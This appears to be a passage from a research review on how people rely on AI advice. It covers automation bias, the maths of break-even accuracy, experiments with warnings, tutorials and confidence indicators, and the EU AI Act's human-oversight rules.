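The paper favours the strategy-graded standard. Suppose an AI recommends lending to two applicants with identical applications, and only one repays. If we judge by outcome, the lender was right to follow the AI about the applicant who repaid and wrong to follow it about the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

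Some mistakes still count against people under strategy grading, because what they should expect depends on what they know about the case. A camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it there.

The main philosophical argument for deferring to AI is the track-record argument, which Lange (2025) discusses in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. If a source is reliably better than you, mixing your own reasons with its verdict risks making you less accurate than if you had just accepted the verdict. Some philosophers conclude that a reliable authority's verdict should replace your own reasons. Lange rejects this for AI, partly because AI systems show few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice a human expert's mistakes.

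Lange argues that people should usually defer to an AI that is demonstrably better than they are, unless the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they know something the AI probably did not consider. As an example of the last exception, a gardener who spilled weedkiller on a plant last week shouldn't simply accept an AI's diagnosis that the plant has a fungus.

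This is a reasonable middle position, and it separates cases that look the same when decisions are judged only by their outcomes. It excuses Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, who had no reason to expect their AI to be bad at questions about films, but not the people in Vicente and Matute's experiments who noticed the AI's mistakes and copied them anyway.

### Two rates behind one score

Many researchers still judge reliance on AI by whether the advice was right. They call it "appropriate reliance" when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice.

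Researchers can judge more exactly whether following AI advice is a mistake if participants answer once before they see it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. A gardener who always follows the app would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

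A total accuracy score combines the two rates, so it can rise while people catch fewer errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI used photographs and specifications. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation of each.

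| | Overall verdict only | Separate assessments and explanations too |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the extra information did better overall because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. The difference in how often they rejected wrong advice could be due to chance, but nothing suggests they had become better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the extra information would have lowered their accuracy from about 50% to 46%.

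The experiment also illustrates the case for deferring. Participants rejected the AI's advice 30.5% of the time, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was right. Someone who accepted all of the advice would have scored 75%, higher than any group's score.

How often people follow an AI also doesn't show whether they are right to follow it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The person can be right every time if they reject only wrong recommendations, but their accuracy is 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

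In many decisions, people can also choose an option between accepting and rejecting the AI's advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were about as likely to adopt a plan the AI had named when the advice was poor as when it was good. But they were more selective about choosing treatments one step away from the AI's, which helped protect the quality of their decisions when the advice was poor.

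### How accurate an AI has to be

Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments allow a rough estimate of how accurate an AI must be to do more good than harm. Take the averages from the first one, a gain of about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and a loss of about 15 when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right a fraction *a* of the time, the average effect is:

net change = 25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 15

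This is zero when *a* is 0.375, so people neither gain nor lose from the chatbot if it is right 37.5% of the time (about 36% with the unrounded averages). They gain 5 points if it is right 50% of the time, and 21 points if it is right 90% of the time.

The chatbot in the experiment was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it still solved more puzzles on average than people without it, about 51% against 46%. The results that demonstrate cognitive surrender therefore also show that even a very unreliable chatbot can help.

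The break-even point depends on how good people are without AI. In the third experiment, people who got a bonus and feedback did much better alone than people who got neither, so the chatbot had to be right about 53% of the time for them to break even, compared with 31% for the other group. Both figures are rough because the unaided scores come from one puzzle per person.

The calculation assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, suggests that this is reasonable when people don't know how accurate an AI is, because participants then switched to the AI's guess about equally often whether it was good, middling or poor. When they knew its accuracy, they relied less on the weaker AIs and as much as before on the best one. The calculation may therefore overstate the harm from an AI that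 people know to be poor. It may also understate the harm from each mistake by a very good AI, because people who rarely see a mistake have little reason to check.

The break-even point also holds only if all errors are equally harmful. If each mistake the AI causes does ten times as much damage as each mistake it prevents, the break-even point rises to about 86%. If each does fifty times as much damage, the AI must be right about 97% of the time.

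### What the average leaves out

An average gain can hide a loss for one group. Suppose an AI that diagnoses skin conditions is right for 30% of patients with the darkest skin, who make up a tenth of all patients, and for about 97% of the rest. It is right 90% of the time overall, which gives a net gain of 21 points. Applying the same formula to each group gives a loss of 3 points for the patients with the darkest skin and a gain of about 24 for the others.

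Accuracy can't reveal a bias at all when the options are equally good, as the serious applicants were in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment.

People can also mistake a shared error for independent confirmation. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the same model assessed both photographs and specifications, so the two assessments could easily share a mistake. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. But when they agreed, showing people both assessments raised their acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Two people who compare answers from the same chatbot can be misled in a similar way.

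Accuracy scores also count "I don't know" the same as a confident mistake, since neither is correct. But someone who knows they are unsure can ask a colleague or put off the decision. With AI, participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study became less accurate but much more confident, so they had less reason to ask or wait.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer against which to score advice. For example, whether to move abroad for a job depends partly on how much someone values their career and living near their parents. An AI may know more about salaries and rents, but it can't have a better track record on how much a career or being near their parents should matter to that person. The track-record argument therefore supports deferring to it about the facts but not about the final choice.

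### People, AI and both together

If an AI is better than its user, the user's involvement could make decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

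The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 SD. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 SD worse than the AI alone. One of the pooled studies shows this contrast clearly because it used the same set-up and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
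|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In nearly all the experiments, people made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 SD better than people alone. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did 0.35 SD worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

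Newer AI therefore doesn't seem to have solved the problem, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Excluding outlying experiments reduces it to 0.20 SD. Part of it may also be luck, because the better of two measured scores is sometimes higher only by chance. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those studies may have differed in other ways.

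Trials with physicians show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with an LLM and 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

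Later trials found that AI helped more. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians using a version of GPT designed for collaboration scored 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when the AI gave the first opinion, and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI assistant raised physicians' adjusted diagnostic accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a trial from the same year that also tested AI as a first and second opinion did not show that clinicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

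As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and this evidence favours deferring to them more on those tasks. But the evidence doesn't show that a hospital could safely leave out the doctor. A written case contains only the facts its author thought relevant, and a doctor may notice something about a patient that nobody has recorded.

Matching the better of the person and the AI may also be too low a target if each has information the other lacks. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people's decisions with the best result possible from combining their own predictions with the AI's recommendations.

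### Planted errors and real ones

How often AI advice harms people in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often people adopt its errors when they would otherwise have been right. Researchers who plant errors set the AI's error rate themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues' AI was wrong about almost every question, and Shaw and Nave's was wrong about half the time. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the supposed AI was wrong about 30% of the time once it had gained the radiologists' trust.

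Marcoccia and colleagues explain that following AI advice is usually rational, so when the advice is good, researchers can't easily tell whether people have stopped judging independently or are delegating sensibly.

Suppose people adopt 80% of the wrong answers an AI gives them. If the AI is wrong half the time, they adopt a wrong answer in 40 of every 100 consultations. If it is wrong 2% of the time, they adopt fewer than two per 100, and they would have made some of those mistakes without the AI.

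The 80% might not hold in ordinary use. Someone who sees one error in every fifty answers has less reason to look for errors than someone who sees one in every two. Planted errors can also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Qazi and colleagues planted mistakes that trained doctors should have been able to identify, but an AI's own mistakes may cluster in unusual cases that doctors also find hard. Doctors would then catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, but they would also have got more of those cases wrong without AI.

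To measure the real rate of harm, researchers would have to sample ordinary consultations, establish the right answers independently, and compare AI users' decisions with those of similar people who had no AI.

### How reliance changes with use

People need time to learn where an AI fails, so a single session can't show whether they come to rely on it sensibly. Wang and Baiocchi therefore divide the overall effect of an algorithm's help into an immediate effect on first-time users and a habituation effect, which is how much the effect changes once people are used to it:

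overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose prescribing software raises accuracy by 8 points for first-time users but by only 3 points for doctors who have used it for six months. The habituation effect is −5 points, perhaps because the doctors have stopped checking its advice or started ignoring its alerts. Now suppose different software lowers accuracy by 2 points for first-time users but raises it by 3 points for doctors who have used it for six months. The habituation effect is +5 points, probably because the doctors have learned when to trust it. A trial that measured only the overall effect after six months would show a gain of 3 points in both cases.

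Some trials decide at random, case by case, whether a doctor gets help from AI software. This can give misleading results if help on one case changes how the doctor handles the next. For example, doctors who have come to depend on the software may do worse on the cases without it, which makes the software look more useful than it is. Wang and Baiocchi recommend that some people have help throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop at different times.

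Their method assumes a tool that gives one recommendation at a time and stays the same throughout the trial. Researchers would have to adapt it for chatbots, which answer in many ways and which companies regularly update. A doctor who has learned where one version fails may have to start again with the next.

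## Whether warnings, training and human oversight protect people

Experiments seem to conflict on whether warnings help keep people from adopting an AI's mistakes and opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants that their writing assistant was biased, but these participants' opinions shifted about as far as the opinions of people who weren't warned. Vicente and Matute told participants that an AI could be wrong, and in most of their comparisons those participants copied fewer of its mistakes.

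Williams-Ceci's team warned some of the 1,097 participants in its second experiment about the bias before they wrote, and told others straight afterwards. "Nothing helped," her colleague Mor Naaman told Scientific American. This surprised Williams-Ceci, who told Dolan that the team had expected a warning to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation. The participants were spread over several groups and four topics, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

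### Warnings about mistakes people can see

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) reused the task from their work on bias inheritance. People classified 60 tissue samples with an AI that was wrong about ten of them, and then classified 25 more without it.

Each of the 175 students in the first experiment read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

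| Experiment and group | With AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to stress the risk of error than the rate of success. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was in that direction but could easily be due to chance. Only the difference between "20% wrong" and no information was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the samples that people classified with the AI.

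The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on, even though the task and wording were the same. Once the AI was off, the warned group in the third experiment did better than the unwarned group, but again not significantly. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still reduced bias inheritance, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, and the warned group did not. This is weak support, since the warned group's 15% error rate is halfway between the 6% of people who never had the AI and the 24% of the unwarned group. The experiments suggest that a warning helps somewhat, but how much is hard to predict.

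Participants in the third experiment copied about a third of the AI's errors, even though most said they had noticed that it made mistakes. The unwarned group was almost as likely to report noticing errors (81%) as the warned group (85%), and both groups put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

Warnings may also have a downside that this task can't show. People could do the task almost perfectly alone, so they lost nothing by ignoring the AI. If a warning led someone who needs the AI's help to ignore it, they could do much worse.

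### Warnings about persuasion

Perhaps warnings only work on visible errors or on questions of fact. Anyone can check a wrong label on a tissue sample by looking at the cells below it, whereas a slanted suggestion for an essay on the death penalty may contain no mistake to find. The samples also have a right answer, while the death penalty is a matter of opinion.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, provide good evidence against both explanations. They had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with a chatbot, which argued against each participant's view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 topics in the other. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that developers and others can prompt LLMs to persuade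 or manipulate, and that LLMs may present information selectively. The warning cut the shift in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), even though the questions were matters of opinion and the slant was no easier to see than in the essays.

The warning reduced the average shift in opinion by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. The two figures differ because the shift varied widely, and Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic or style of argument before averaging. Some of the shift may not have been persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. If so, the warning prevented a larger share of the real persuasion. On the other hand, people who have just read about manipulation may want to appear hard to manipulate,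 which could make the warning look more effective than it was. The measure of opinion in the housing experiment included a decision about a donation, which partly guarded against this.

In the Grok experiment, a specific warning was not clearly better than a general one. Orchinik and Rand also told some people which side the chatbot would argue for, and this reduced the shift by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning.

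DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, seem to have found the opposite. ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. One group first read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, but this warning had no effect. Another group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and their beliefs changed 23% less than those of people who read nothing. A third group also read true statements suggesting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its politicians; their beliefs changed 28% less.

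But the two general warnings were quite different. Orchinik and Rand told people that the chatbot might be trying to manipulate them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice described bias as a fault that developers try to correct, and advised people to treat AI systems as "helpful tools". Giving people a reason to resist may therefore matter more than making the warning precise. This is only a plausible reading, because the experiments used different topics and chatbots.

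How warned people responded to the chatbot may help explain why warnings failed with autocomplete. DiGiuseppe and Robison had an LLM compare transcripts of the conversations and found that people who read the strongest warning wrote and argued more. They found little sign that these people just dismissed what the chatbot told them. This fits Tomaino's finding that people who argue back change their minds less.

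A writer can't argue with an autocomplete suggestion, only accept it, delete it or keep typing. Bhat and colleagues' interviews suggest that by then it has already interrupted the writer's own search for ideas. If people also infer their opinions from what they have written, knowing that the assistant was biased won't undo the essay's effect on those opinions. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions. Putting a warning beside each suggestion would test this, especially if some writers also had to type an objection to the suggestion.

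### When the AI is right

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment also shows that the suspicion that would protect people from a dishonest chatbot can make it harder for a truthful one to correct them. The researchers had told ChatGPT to be truthful, and it argued for the consensus view among economists. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest warning.

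Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in generative AI after their warning, which is somewhat reassuring. But people who trust AI in general may still resist a particular correction, and the study did not test whether the warning would make a truthful chatbot less persuasive. Ideally, a warning would help people tell good arguments from bad ones. If it only makes them harder to persuade, it is useful when the chatbot is likely to mislead them but harmful otherwise.

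### Teaching people how AI works

Training might protect people better than a warning, because someone who understands how a chatbot produces its answers may be able to judge each one. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial in which people play the part of an LLM in training. Participants predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose between replies to earn a reward. Some of the examples involve stereotypes, emotional appeals and manipulation.

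The 274 participants either took the tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then dealt with a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels while promoting certain ones. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the people who watched the video had been persuaded, about 37% of those who took the tutorial would have been. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction in odds of 4% to 65%.

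The chatbots succeeded less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the tutorial may have made people harder to persuade for good causes too. Among those who paid, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity on average and less to the chatbot with no cause. That would suggest better judgement, but these groups were small. Fan and colleagues tested everyone straight after the tutorial, so the benefit could be short-lived.

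GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that partisan chatbots had less influence on people who already had some understanding of AI. Those people may also have differed in education or in how firmly they held their views, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment with random assignment.

General training offers limited protection. A doctor who knows that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong still has to work out whether it is wrong about a particular patient. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians missed planted errors despite having taken a 20-hour course on AI. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, taking an implicit-association test made people's choices less stereotyped but did not significantly reduce the AI's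 influence.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi and colleagues therefore tried to give physicians that information in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

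Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Under the plan in the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would determine the colour of the light. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident.

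Suppose ChatGPT is right 90% of the time on the medical tests. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 94% average 98%, so it is orange. Under this cautious rule, many correct recommendations would probably get an orange light, but a busy physician could check the red ones first.

This is some of the best evidence that a safeguard can help professionals. But the score combines cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so the light may have helped the physicians reject errors, accept sound advice or both. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. Like the first trial, it had no comparison group without AI.

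### When the checking models share the error

The light is useful only if the three models detect mistakes in ChatGPT's recommendations. Suppose each has a 20% chance of confidently approving a wrong recommendation. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same mistakes, all three will approve it 20% of the time, so the second and third models add nothing.

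LLMs fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 models, found that errors overlap more between models developed by the same company. In the planned version of the light, one of the three raters was the model that had given the advice. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also cites evidence that models tend to prefer their own output.

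Comparing answers from several models can offer less protection when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Medicine may be different, but a doctor should not treat agreement among several models as agreement among independent colleagues.

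Researchers can sometimes detect errors without knowing the right answer by looking for contradictions. If a model outputs both a claim and its opposite, one of them must be wrong. But this method can't detect an error if all the models are wrong in the same consistent way, because their answers won't contradict each other.

Qazi and colleagues' trial couldn't reveal this weakness, because the researchers had planted the errors. GPT-5.1 may easily detect a flaw inserted into its recommendation, but it is much less likely to detect a mistake that comes from something false it has learned, and the other models may have learned the same thing. The light could then be orange or even green, which might make the physician more confident in the mistaken recommendation. To test this, the researchers would have to repeat the trial with ChatGPT's own mistakes.

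### Giving people a way to check

A system could help users check the evidence themselves. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try a supposed health assistant that gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger treats cancer better than chemotherapy. Each group's assistant had either no means of checking, a small warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, or a button that people had to click before continuing.

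In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that nearly half of the people who had the choice clicked the verification button. People who checked found the false information less credible, but the icon alone was not enough. Those who chose to check may already have been suspicious, so the compulsory button is the fairer test of whether checking helps.

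The share who checked is probably higher than it would be in daily life, because each participant asked one question, knew they were testing a new product and had the button in front of them. Someone who asks a chatbot 30 questions a day is unlikely to check half the answers.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied a more natural situation. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered three of the questions correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

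Some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, depending mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots rather than on the particular answer. This seriously weakens the idea that users will catch errors if they have the tools, because the people who most need to check may be the least likely to do it. Those who check everything also waste effort on correct answers.

People who consulted another AI were more accurate, but people who searched the web were not. Yazan and colleagues say this may be because searching can turn up more misinformation. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people who searched online about false or misleading news articles became 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. The result for the second AI needs the same caution as the traffic light result, because the researchers had chosen the first AI's wrong answers and another chatbot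 was not especially likely to repeat them.

### Explanations, and answering first

Explanations may not help people catch more of an AI's errors, though many computer scientists hoped they would. A wrong recommendation can come with a convincing explanation, and someone who hasn't yet formed a view may consider only whether the explanation sounds reasonable, not whether a different answer would be better.

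In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose fictional patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An AI deliberately biased, for example, to overdiagnose pneumonia in patients over 80 lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, the drop was 9.1 points. The highlighting often marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have exposed the bias, but the 2-point difference could be due to chance.

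In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with ones lower in carbohydrates, using advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, ask for the advice or wait for it. The researchers called these obstacles "cognitive forcing", and people who faced them followed wrong advice less often. A person who has already picked an ingredient will notice if the AI picks a different one, which gives them a reason to think again.

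People disliked the most protective obstacles, which makes companies less likely to use them. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so they may widen the gap between careful and careless users.

Newer results are mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments and found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, people given more detailed explanations accepted more of the right advice but were no better at rejecting the wrong advice. But some explanations are easier to check than others. A doctor can't tell from a highlighted patch on an X-ray why it matters, whereas an LLM can list the findings for and against a diagnosis, and the doctor can check each one against the patient's records.

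Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't always help people. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians gained somewhat more when the AI gave the first opinion than when it gave the second. A good AI may suggest possibilities that a doctor would otherwise miss, and a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to consider them. Glickman and Sharot's participants judged the faces before they saw the algorithm's answer and still adopted its bias. Practising alone first didn't protect people in Vicente and Matute's earlier study either. Answering first therefore seems most useful when a person is good at the task, the AI is unreliable and the main danger is accepting a single wrong answer without thinking.

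### What EU law requires

Legislators have put a lot of faith in human oversight. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

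- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by recognising faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

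The Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

The duty to help overseers remain aware of automation bias is unusual, since few laws mention a specific psychological tendency. But awareness is a low standard, because the warned participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment knew the AI could be wrong, and this hardly helped them while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute also point out that current laws don't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need.

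### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can judge which recommendations are wrong. People are mostly poor at this, so they accept bad recommendations and overrule good ones.

Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. A government might be unwilling to use a flawed algorithm alone but willing to use it if an official has to approve each decision. If something goes wrong, the official gets the blame, even though the agency chose the algorithm and a company built it. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public should be able to review that justification and evidence.

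Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that oversight is only one of the Act's safeguards, alongside rules on accuracy, training data, record-keeping and risk management, so the Act doesn't depend on the overseer catching everything. A person who can overrule the system can also listen to someone who disputes a decision, take account of facts the system doesn't have, and stop it when it plainly fails. The judges who departed from risk scores in Virginia show that professionals do use this power when they have goals of their own, although not always in ways that improve results.

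Defenders can also point out that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. If tests showed that reviewers routinely missed a system's errors, the provider would struggle to argue that it had met this requirement. Read this way, the Act comes close to what Green wants, but it doesn't say how many errors a reviewer has to catch. A provider could therefore try to satisfy the requirement with a warning, a training course and a button for overruling the system.

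Part of this dispute is about what to compare oversight with. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the AI was wrong about 17% of the 60 samples. People who had been warned and worked with the AI got about 6% wrong, while people who worked alone got about 3% wrong. Human oversight therefore removed more than half of the errors the AI would have made by itself, but the error rate was still roughly double that of people working without it. Defenders of oversight tend to compare it with letting the AI decide, while Green is worried about how it compares with not using the AI at all. On harder tasks, where the AI is better than the person, people could easily make fewer errors with the AI than alone.

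An organisation could find out which situation it is in by testing its own reviewers. Airports already test their staff by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A hospital or employer could similarly insert known errors into the recommendations its reviewers see, provided it corrected them before they affected anyone. It would also need to include mistakes the AI had really made, because reviewers who catch planted errors may still miss those.
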